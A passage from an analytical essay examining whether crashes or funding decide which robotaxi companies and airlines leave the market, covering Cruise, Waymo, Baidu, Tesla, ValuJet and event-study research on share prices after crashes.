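Passengers had no chance to punish Cruise, because California and then the company took the driverless cars off the road. GM's shareholders seem to have cared more about the expense than the crash. GM's shares rose about 3% in after-hours trading when it announced that it was giving up on robotaxis, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

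### Why GM closed the business

The accident, the withheld information, and the cost of the business are all plausible explanations for the exit. GM (2024) cited only the cost of the business. It attributed its decision to the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the service and to growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

Cruise's losses make that believable. In its annual results that January, GM (2024) had reported an operating loss at Cruise of $3.48 billion for 2023, up from $3.24 billion in 2022. News coverage often quoted a 2023 loss of $2.7 billion, which was based on a different measure of profit. According to KQED's report, Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million in revenue since GM bought control in 2016. Cruise had incurred most of those losses before the crash.

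But the cost can't easily explain the timing. GM had put up with large losses for years and had planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025, yet it began cutting back after the crash. In January 2024 it planned to spend $1 billion less on Cruise that year (Michigan Public, 2024). Even then, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that the company remained committed to the robotaxi unit and that the unit's basic technology was sound (Smart Cities Dive). That autumn Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas (CleanTechnica, *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*).

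The suspension connects the crash to GM's decision, so the DMV's reasons for it matter. The DMV said that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The first reason would have applied even if Cruise had been candid. Koopman nevertheless thinks poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

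The dates suggest that the DMV suspended Cruise partly because it believed the company had misled it. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but let the cars keep running for another 11 days. At an angry meeting on 16 October, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A week later, a contact in the governor's office told Cruise's consultant that the DMV was "pissed" because it did not believe Cruise had shown it the full video. If the DMV had considered the software fault alone an emergency, it would probably have acted sooner, although 11 days might also be a normal time for a regulator to study a crash and draft an order.

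The most likely explanation combines all three causes. Concealment turned a fixable software fault into an open-ended suspension and led to the departure of the company's leaders. The suspension stopped Cruise from growing while Waymo expanded, so the competition that GM cited was partly a result of the crash. Catching up would then have cost billions more. GM might eventually have given up on Cruise without any crash, as Ford did with its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. But GM would have been much less likely to do so in December 2024 if Cruise had been carrying paying passengers in several cities.

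### What full disclosure would probably have changed

If Cruise had told every agency about the dragging on the morning of 3 October and grounded its fleet, as its own staff had suggested, the DMV might still have suspended its permits, because a car that drives off with a person underneath is plainly unsafe. The DMV would certainly have asked why this had happened and how Cruise had tested the repair. It later made answers to both questions a condition for lifting the suspension.

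Cruise could have answered those questions fairly soon. By the time it filed the recall on 2 November, it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still in the same circumstances. It also had some goodwill left. Its vice president of global government affairs wrote to colleagues that, even after the angry meeting on 16 October, a California Highway Patrol official had told her he was still the company's advocate. A reasonable guess is that Cruise would have stopped operating for a few months and returned with a smaller fleet. It would almost certainly have avoided the fines, which all concerned disclosure, and Vogt would have had a better chance of keeping his job.

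Even with disclosure, GM would have had to decide whether to keep funding Cruise, which was losing more than $3 billion a year but would still have had a service to expand. GM might well have continued for another year or two.

Other companies could therefore draw mixed lessons from the case. Cruise's silence gained it three weeks of normal operation but then did it far more harm than candour would have. Officials might have taken much longer to find out, though, if the video had also frozen in the afternoon meeting. They would probably have learned the truth eventually, because bystanders had posted footage of the car's final position online. One of Cruise's engineers warned on the first morning that anyone could compare that footage with Cruise's own video and see that the car had moved. A company whose accidents happen out of public view would have less reason to expect to be found out.

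### Where the people and technology went

GM left the robotaxi business but kept much of what it had bought. It merged Cruise's technical staff with its own engineers to work on Super Cruise, which steers without the driver's hands on the wheel but requires the driver to watch the road. Cruise had about 2,300 employees when GM stopped funding it, and in February 2025 it announced that it would cut about half of its remaining workforce.

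In 2024, within months of resigning from Cruise, Vogt co-founded the Bot Company, which develops household robots, and raised $150 million from investors. The federal criminal charge named only Cruise. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there, but leaving Cruise did not bar anyone from the industry.

GM has since returned to more ambitious automation. In October 2025 it announced that drivers of its electric Cadillac Escalade IQ would be able to take their eyes off the road on highways from 2028. It said it was using Cruise's technology to develop the system. GM sells millions of vehicles a year, so software based on Cruise's could eventually run in far more cars than the 950 that Cruise recalled.

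## Robotaxi companies that survived suspensions, and companies that quit without a crash

Uber and Cruise both had a serious accident and left the business, but those two cases alone can't show how much the accidents mattered. Waymo, Pony.ai, Baidu and Tesla have all been in trouble with regulators or courts, and all still operate. Argo AI, Apple and Starsky Robotics quit without having had a serious accident. On this evidence, access to money is a better predictor than accidents of which companies stay, although few of the survivors had an accident as bad as Cruise's.

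### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's post describing the car ploughing through cones, swerving near trucks and driving away from the police. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled 3,871 cars for a software update to help them cope better with roadworks and emergency closures. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

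The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public only six days later, when a local newspaper reported it (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

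The order was still in force on 19 November and has no end date. The DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo again paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The loss is limited because Waymo had offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

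The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, compared with 22 days after Cruise's crash. Waymo said its cars had hit and injured nobody in Burlingame, so a regulator can respond to a near miss. Customers and courts rarely can, because customers may never hear of it and courts have no victim to compensate. The DMV also restricted Waymo less than it had Cruise, adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and leaving its city service alone.

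Waymo's overall safety record is much better than the DMV's language might suggest. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury, compared with human drivers in similar conditions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars crash 68% less than human drivers, with Austin apparently an exception. A study published in the autumn found that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers was widest in Phoenix (Archer, 2026, *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*).

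Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so miles from earlier years may be a poor guide to the safety of the current ones. An average can also hide a danger that arises in only a few of the miles. Public freeway service was less than eight months old when the count ended, so most of the miles were probably on city streets, and very few can have been beside road crews. Waymo's cars could therefore injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as the company says, and still endanger someone repairing a closed lane, as the DMV says.

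It is harder to say whether Waymo was reckless. It returned to freeways with a repair that turned out to be inadequate, which is a bad sign, but it had also stopped the service nationwide even though California could restrict it only within the state. Cruise's managers, by contrast, kept their fleet running for three weeks with a fault they knew about.

Passengers don't seem to have abandoned Waymo, which still provides more than half a million rides a week. Those who wanted a different robotaxi would have trouble finding one, because Waymo provides over 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States, according to Aleksandar Bauranov's 2026 essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. The last step, replacement by a safer firm, is therefore missing for now. If California shut Waymo down, most of its passengers would go back to cars with human drivers, who the available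 figures suggest crash more.

### Pony.ai and Baidu

Pony.ai, which develops robotaxis in China and the United States, has lost more permits in California than Waymo has. In October 2021 one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, injuring nobody. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit the next month. In May 2022 the DMV also revoked its permit to test with safety drivers, because Pony.ai had not properly monitored those drivers' driving records.

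California's decisions had no force in China, where Pony.ai kept growing. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in November 2025, and its fleet passed 1,000 cars in 2026, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the robotaxi industry. Uber had also escaped California's regulators, on a smaller scale, by moving its test cars to Arizona. A regulator can remove a firm from its own territory, but the firm can survive if it has investors and another territory to operate in. Pony.ai's growth is not evidence of whether it became safer.

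Baidu, the Chinese search company, had a much bigger failure at home. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese technology writer, gave a worse account, in which the cars had lost contact with Baidu's remote computers and stopped where they were, as designed. Other drivers hit some of them from behind, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours while the car's emergency button failed to bring help. Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause.

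Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and the authorities kept it shut while they investigated. The central government then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, so no company could add cars, start a test project or enter another city. On the day Bloomberg reported the freeze, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9%, and those of its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide each fell by around 2% (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026).

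These one-day movements aren't adjusted for the wider market, but their direction is informative. If investors had expected Baidu's customers to move to more reliable operators, the competitors' shares should have risen. The freeze was a reason for them to fall, because it stopped Pony.ai and WeRide from expanding into whatever business Baidu had lost. Baidu's failure seems to have hurt its rivals.

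Regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and were issuing licences again by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again book Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan in early August. The suspension had lasted about four months. Service was limited to the outskirts, and some users in one district could place an order but no car accepted it.

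Baidu kept expanding elsewhere. It began road tests in London in late July, days before its Wuhan service resumed. In November it was still China's largest robotaxi operator, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Baidu changed its terms of use in August, according to FintecDaily. The new terms protect Baidu more clearly than its passengers, who now accept when they book that the technology is still being tested and that network faults, power cuts and hacking are known risks.

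Hello, a smaller Chinese operator best known for shared bicycles, had an accident much closer to Cruise's. It began trial robotaxi rides in Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, and in December a pedestrian ended up under another of its cars. Hello's service there stopped, and the city said it had no date for a restart. If the service never returns, Hello will be a second case of a robotaxi operator leaving a market after badly hurting a pedestrian.

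### Tesla

Tesla is the hardest case to explain if deaths drive companies out of the market. Its driver-assistance software, sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes, but the driver remains legally in charge. In April 2024 federal regulators said they had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to update the software's warnings. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used federal filings to identify three later fatal crashes in which the software was on, although it may not have caused them.

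Courts have been slow to penalise Tesla, and the penalties have been small for a company of its size. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. The verdict came more than six years after her death, and the sum was less than Tesla's average daily revenue in 2024. Still, the case shows that a court can penalise a firm for harming a bystander.

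In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers about what its software could do. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but held off on a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars to give the company a chance to correct the problem. Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept its licence.

Since then Tesla has gone further into driverless cars with the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi. It was in eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The crash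 rate can't be calculated without the number of miles driven.

There is more data on FSD, but people disagree about what it means. Tesla says cars using the software have about a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a pseudonymous critic of the company, used Tesla's own reports to count 950 crashes in which airbags went off between January and September. It found that city crashes had risen by 186% in a year and highway crashes by 160%, faster than the miles driven. The critic is not a neutral source, and Tesla's drivers have been using the software more in cities, where driving is harder. But outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes in the federal database. Waymo publishes more, so journalists and regulators can criticise it in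 more detail. If customers do punish unsafe firms, redaction gives Tesla some protection.

Tesla also has financial protection that Uber's and Cruise's self-driving units lacked. It makes most of its money by selling cars, and many of its shareholders value it for the driverless cars it promises. Abandoning self-driving would probably reduce its market value by more than the lawsuits have cost it.

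### Companies that left without a serious accident

Argo AI developed self-driving systems for Ford and Volkswagen, which had invested billions of dollars in it. The two carmakers stopped funding it in October 2022, and it closed, although nobody had blamed its cars for a serious accident. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to driver assistance. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

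Apple worked on a car for about a decade but never sold one. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion. In February 2024, Apple told its staff that the project was over, and many of them moved to its work on generative AI. Apple had ample money to continue but evidently thought it could use it better elsewhere, so an owner's willingness to pay matters as well as its ability.

Starsky Robotics bears more directly on whether the market rewards safety. The small start-up developed trucks that drove themselves on highways and had remote human drivers for the rest of the journey. In June 2019 it sent a truck down a public highway in Florida with nobody inside. A funding round collapsed that November, and the company closed in early 2020. In his essay *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020), its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that investors did not value the nearly two years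 of safety engineering Starsky had done before the Florida run. A demonstration could show them a new feature, but not that a truck had become less likely to kill someone, and they had no good way to check a founder's claim that it had.

Founders of failed companies have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, and Seltz-Axmacher gave others as well. Machine learning had improved more slowly than the industry expected, investors had cooled on autonomous trucks generally, and trucking companies were poor customers for new technology. Still, the mechanism he described is plausible even if Starsky was a bad business. Investors who can't observe safety tend to fund what they can observe, so a start-up that moves engineers from safety to features will look better at its next funding round unless something goes wrong first. If so, investors were favoring companies that did less safety work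 before any accident had happened, and an accident would have to be very costly to reverse that.

### Whether money explains departures better than crashes

| Company | Worst event before the outcome | Official restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky Robotics | No serious accident | None | Closed in 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Killed a pedestrian | Arizona suspended testing | Sold in 2020 |
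| Argo AI | No serious accident blamed on its cars | None | Closed in 2022 |
| Apple | No serious accident | None | Cancelled in 2024 |
| Cruise | Dragged a pedestrian | California suspended driverless permits | Lost its funding in 2024 |
| Pony.ai | Hit a divider and a sign | Lost its Californian permits | Grew in China |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | Stranded passengers in over 100 cars | Four-month halt in Wuhan | Still China's largest operator |
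| Waymo | Repeatedly entered construction zones | Barred from Californian freeways | Operating on city streets |
| Tesla | Fatal crashes with Autopilot in use | Threatened sales suspension | Expanding its robotaxi service |

Three of the five companies that left had no serious accident, and Tesla stayed despite many deaths. A serious accident is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to leave. All five left after their owners or investors decided to stop funding them, while the four that stayed kept their funding.

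This result is partly true by definition. An unprofitable company closes when its money runs out, whatever the reason, so saying that it lost its funding may not explain why it closed. We also need to know why the backers stopped paying. An accident can't have been the reason at Argo, Apple or Starsky, and it was probably a minor one at Uber. Cruise is the only case where an accident, through the suspension and the concealment, clearly affected the owner's decision to stop funding the company.

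The comparison has other weaknesses. Its nine well-known companies are not a random sample, and it leaves out start-ups that failed quietly. The events also differ greatly in severity. Pony.ai hit a sign, and Waymo's freeway incidents in November injured nobody, so their survival doesn't show that a richer Cruise would have survived. Tesla's fatal crashes are comparable in severity, but its drivers shared the blame and regulators never took its software off the road.

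The cases do support the more modest claim that an accident, or the suspension that follows it, adds delay and cost to a business that is already losing money. Owners who were close to giving up may then quit, while owners with plenty of money and high hopes wait it out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has supported Waymo since long before it had paying passengers, and Baidu can fall back on its search business. Neither source of money depends on how carefully the company drives, so accidents will tend to remove the poorer firms, which may or may not be the careless ones.

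### The same mistake at other companies

Cruise's departure would still have made robotaxis safer if its competitors had learned from the crash. Bauranov argues that they did not learn enough. Cruise's collision became a disaster because the car tried to pull over after hitting someone, dragging the person along. Eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and also tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Cruise's consultants had published a detailed account of the dragging about five months before the Waymo crash, so Waymo's engineers could have read it.

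Bauranov searched the federal incident database for the two years after Cruise's crash and found robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Similarly, Hello's car in Zhuzhou did not stop at once after its November collision. Bauranov also found that passengers repeatedly opened doors into traffic and that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

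The essay gives examples but no rate, which limits how much it can prove. Waymo's fleet grew quickly over those two years, so the number of such incidents could rise even if each car became less likely to cause one. Moving after a minor collision is sometimes right, since a stopped car can block an ambulance, but it is hard to detect whether anyone is underneath. Still, a car dragged a barrier past five parked cars, which shows that at least one competitor's software could not reliably detect when it was pulling something, a problem uncomfortably close to what went wrong at Cruise.

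Bauranov blames the way the United States regulates these cars. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, can make a company recall vehicles that share a defect, which works well for a faulty ignition switch. But it can't order every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour discovered in one operator's cars. He wants Congress to give it that power, with deadlines, and to set up confidential reporting of near misses. NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, so it would struggle to use new powers.

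According to Bauranov, Waymo and the truck developer Aurora accept that public trust could limit their growth, and Waymo's chief executive has spoken in favour of government regulation, while Tesla resists standardised reporting and outside oversight. Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its injury record, which is a reasonable response to the charge that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. The record doesn't address the concern of Bauranov, who thinks comparisons with human drivers can hide failures peculiar to machines and wants the industry to aim for "zero repeats".

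China has come closer to what he proposes. In June 2026, less than three months after the Wuhan outage, officials completed a draft national standard that would require every self-driving system to control the car safely by itself when it loses its connection or remote help fails. The 凤凰网 commentary on the outage noted that Baidu would have to prove its cars could do this. So would Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not failed in Wuhan.

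## Airlines and aircraft makers after fatal crashes

Robotaxi companies are too few and too young to show how often a crash ends a business. Aviation has decades of crashes, and the share prices of many of the companies involved show how investors reacted. This record only weakly supports Gattuso, who offered ValuJet and one other airline as proof that carelessness is bad for business. ValuJet was flying again within five months of its crash and later took another airline's name. Boeing lost tens of billions of dollars after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, but it remains one of the world's two main makers of large passenger jets.

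### ValuJet's return

ValuJet began selling cheap flights from Atlanta in October 1993 with two DC-9 jets, and by May 1996 it had 52 aircraft. The executive who took over operations and maintenance in 1994 later told investigators that the airline had been adding planes "as fast as we could get them", and that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", according to the NTSB's official report on the ValuJet crash, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). ValuJet could grow so quickly partly because it paid other companies, including SabreTech in Miami, to do its heavy maintenance. Staffing agencies supplied three-quarters of the 587 people who worked on three ValuJet jets at SabreTech in early 1996, and only about a third of those agency workers held a mechanic's licence.

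The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and inspects American airlines, had signs of trouble at ValuJet before the crash. In February 1996 a report from its headquarters counted 46 violations by the airline since 1993 and suggested making it qualify for its licence again. The FAA's monitoring software had flagged ValuJet in most of the months the report examined. The Atlanta office that supervised the airline did not receive the report until after the crash, although a headquarters employee passed on the main concerns. Later in February the office began a 120-day special inspection and warned ValuJet that it did not seem to have a structure that could handle its growth. The office had asked for more inspectors and been refused. FAA staff carried out 1,471 maintenance inspections of ValuJet before the crash, but none of the lead inspectors responsible for the airline's maintenance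 ever completed one at SabreTech.

This is fairly good evidence of recklessness, because it predates the crash and comes from a regulator that inspected ValuJet's competitors too.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet loaded boxes of old oxygen generators from SabreTech, a contractor, into the hold of Flight 592. The generators make oxygen for passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech had not fitted safety caps or labelled the generators as hazardous. At least one went off and started a fire, and the plane crashed in the Everglades ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB blamed SabreTech for the packing, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractors, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. Lopez reported in Flight International that the NTSB had recommended that equipment in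 1988.

The FAA kept defending ValuJet for a month. A member of Congress told a US House of Representatives hearing that the agency's head had called the airline safe on 11 June. A week later the FAA grounded ValuJet under an agreement in which the airline also paid $2 million towards the agency's costs. The member suspected the reversal was political and asked why the FAA had not acted six months earlier if ValuJet was unsafe.

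ValuJet was grounded for 15 weeks. The FAA made it retrain its pilots and maintenance staff, hire more managers and use fewer contractors. The US Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (1996) then found the company fit to fly under the same chairman and the same president, over the objections of the flight attendants' union. ValuJet restarted on 30 September with up to nine aircraft, down from 51 before the shutdown.

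ValuJet's reputation took longer to repair. Travel Weekly's *AirTran, ValuJet Parent Firms Set Merger Plans* recalled that the press had come to see ValuJet as brilliant at marketing but lacking as an airline. In July 1997 ValuJet announced a merger with AirTran Airways, a smaller airline based in Orlando. AirTran had just carried a record number of passengers and seen its share price double, according to the company history *AirTran Holdings Inc*. ValuJet's parent company was the buyer, but it adopted AirTran's name.

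ValuJet's owners gave up the name but kept the business, so the firm did not exit the market. Customers can punish an airline only if they can recognise it, and someone who had sworn never to fly ValuJet again could have boarded its planes in 1998 without knowing it. But the new AirTran had no fatal crash before Southwest Airlines bought it in 2011, so the changes that the FAA demanded may well have worked. If so, the regulator forced a reckless firm to learn, and customers had little to do with it.

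Other companies did leave after ValuJet's crash. SabreTech closed its Miami repair station in January 1997, eight months later. The NTSB described the closure as voluntary, but an FAA inspection in May 1996 had found untrained staff, uncalibrated tools and out-of-date manuals, and airlines had obvious reasons to take their work elsewhere. A federal jury convicted SabreTech in 1999 of offences involving hazardous materials, though an appeals court overturned most of the verdict two years later. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, reports that the crash also led the FAA to look harder at start-up airlines, and that three of them lost their operating certificates in 1996. The crash therefore seems to have helped remove three start-ups other than ValuJet, which survived.

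Air Florida, Gattuso's other example, did close, but not until two and a half years after its crash. In January 1982 one of its jets took off from Washington with ice on its wings and hit a bridge, killing 78 people, four of them motorists. The airline had expanded rapidly after deregulation and was already losing money. It filed for bankruptcy in July 1984. The crash must have hurt Air Florida, but Braniff, a larger airline that had also expanded too fast, went bankrupt in May 1982 without having had a recent fatal crash.

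### What a crash costs shareholders

Two airlines can't show what usually happens. Economists have therefore studied large numbers of crashes, mostly with event studies.

To see how the calculation works, suppose that an airline's shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. On the first trading day after a crash, the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares would normally fall by 0.6%. They actually fall by 2.1%. The unexplained part is called the abnormal return:

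abnormal return = actual return − expected return = −2.1% − (1.2 × −0.5%) = −1.5%

If the airline was worth $1 billion, the crash cost its shareholders about $15 million. A single result like this is weak evidence, because airline shares often move that much on an ordinary day. Researchers therefore average the results of many crashes, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. The method works only for companies with traded shares, which excludes many of the small carriers that are most likely to fail.

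In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first day and 1.5% over two days. That was a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars, according to *Fear of Flying?*, Rose's 1991 review of the early research. Funari gives 0.94% for the same study. Either way, the loss is small compared with the harm a crash does. Borenstein and Zimmerman called the losses "quite small relative to the total social cost". Even if we value a life at only $1 million, far less than US agencies do today, a crash that kills 50 people does $50 million of harm, about four times the average shareholder loss.

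Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) asked whether investors distinguish between careless and unlucky airlines. They divided 56 accidents into 34 caused by pilot error and 22 for which the airline was not to blame. Shares fell by about 2.3% over two days after the pilot-error crashes, a loss of up to $31 million. The fall after the other crashes was about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors penalize an airline only when it is at fault. But Rose pointed out that the two falls were not statistically distinguishable from each other either, so the study does not establish that investors can tell a careless airline from an unlucky one.

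Andrew Chalk (1987) examined 19 crashes in which a fault in the aircraft might have played a part, and found that the manufacturer lost about $21 million on average, or roughly 4% of its value. He argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so the market must have imposed some of it. But one crash probably dominates the average. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose noted that Chalk's data showed no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed. She also thought investors in 1979 may have been reacting more to the FAA than to damage to the manufacturer's reputation.

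Later work gives more reasons for caution about share-price falls after crashes. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share-price movements after accidents but attributed them to short-term trading, and concluded that these movements give airlines no direct reason to become safer. Guy Kaplanski and Haim Levy (2010) found that the whole American stock market tends to drop after an aviation disaster by far more than the disaster could cost, then recover within days. Part of any one-day fall may therefore reflect brief anxiety among investors.

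A small fall in share price is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nobody punishes unsafe airlines. Rose pointed out that it could equally mean that the threat of punishment works so well that airlines rarely become unsafe, in which case investors would be right to treat most crashes as bad luck. Share prices don't show which explanation is true, but they do show that a typical crash comes nowhere near destroying a listed airline.

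### Whether passengers go elsewhere

Passengers could in principle do airlines more damage than investors, because airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but cannot insure against losing customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of traffic after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. After the 13 crashes they studied from 1978 to 1985, airlines lost traffic equal to about 10 to 15% of a normal month's total, most of it in the first two months. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and it implied more than $100 million in lost revenue per crash, which is hard to reconcile with a $12 million fall in the airline's value.

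Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes research which found that, between 1981 and 1999, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months. Other airlines lost about 5%, so the crash frightened some people away from flying altogether and hurt careful airlines too.

Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal (1998) looked for the same pattern in American share prices after crashes between 1978 and 1996. The airline that crashed lost 1.2% of its value on average. Competitors that shared few routes with it also lost value, which suggests that investors expected people to fly less. Those that shared many routes did better, because they could pick up passengers who were avoiding the crashed airline. Both effects are small, and they partly cancel out for a close competitor.

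Passengers also return quickly after a crash. A comparison of 18 routes found no lasting change in how many people flew on DC-10s after the 1979 disaster. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked one avoided it for two weeks. Rose reports that bookings were within 10% of their earlier level eight weeks after the crash.

Savage explains why passengers do little to discipline unsafe airlines. Fatal crashes are so rare that travellers can learn very little about an airline's current risk from its record, and the causes are often so unusual that it is hard to say whether the airline was at fault. Airlines avoid advertising their safety, because doing so reminds people that planes crash. An airline therefore could not charge more for its tickets if it spent more on safety than its competitors, and it could spend less and still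 charge the normal fare, perhaps for years, until one of its planes crashed.

Savage thinks that passengers can still recognise a "notorious" airline and avoid it. ValuJet would surely have been one in the summer of 1996. But he knew of no research on how an airline becomes notorious, and the FAA grounded ValuJet before anyone could find out whether passengers would have put it out of business by staying away.

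### Why airlines close

If neither shareholders nor passengers usually destroy an airline after a crash, something else must explain why so many airlines have disappeared. Funari followed 98 American passenger airlines from 1990 to 2006, and 49 left her data before the period ended. Bankruptcy accounted for 34 of these departures, including six airlines that lost their FAA certificates. Most of the others merged, sold themselves to a competitor or stopped carrying passengers. Funari lists ValuJet as a merger, so a count of departures can include a reckless firm that never left the market.

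Airlines that left the market did not clearly have worse safety records than those that stayed. The airlines that stayed averaged about ten times as many accidents and incidents per flight, but the difference was not statistically significant, and tiny carriers with very few flights distort these averages. Within a single airline, one more accident or incident in a year was associated with an increase of up to three percentage points in the chance of leaving in the next quarter, from the usual 1.8%. This effect would be large if it were reliable, but it was only marginally significant, and the number of injuries made no consistent difference.

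Accidents before an airline's bankruptcy may also be a result of its financial trouble rather than the cause. An airline that is running out of money can save on training and maintenance today, while the crash that results may be years away. Rose found in earlier work on 35 airlines that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate fell by more than 15% the following year. The effect was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines. However, a Canadian study that Savage describes found that small airlines with higher margins had more accidents. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, reached a result compatible with Rose's for the whole American industry between 1995 and 2018. Passengers fared better when the market was less competitive, which he attributed to airlines spending part of their extra profit on safety.

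Market penalties that weaken an unsafe airline without closing it may make its planes more dangerous for as long as it keeps flying.

Fines are too small to make airlines safer or drive them out of the market. The FAA's 2,314 penalties against passenger airlines between 1990 and mid-2006 averaged about $25,000, and more than half were under $10,000. Funari found no sign that they reduced accidents or injuries. The one very large fine was $9.5 million against Eastern Airlines, which closed in the next quarter but had been in bankruptcy proceedings since 1989. She also examined 55 press releases in which the FAA announced fines. Shares across the industry fell by less than 0.1 per cent, and the airline named in the release lost no more value than its competitors. Investors seem to have treated a fine as slightly bad news for airlines in general.

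Lawsuits looked more effective. Ten more lawsuits against an airline in one quarter were associated with about one fewer injury in the next. However, people sue after a crash, and the quarter after a crash is usually uneventful at any airline, so part of this improvement may just be a return to normal.

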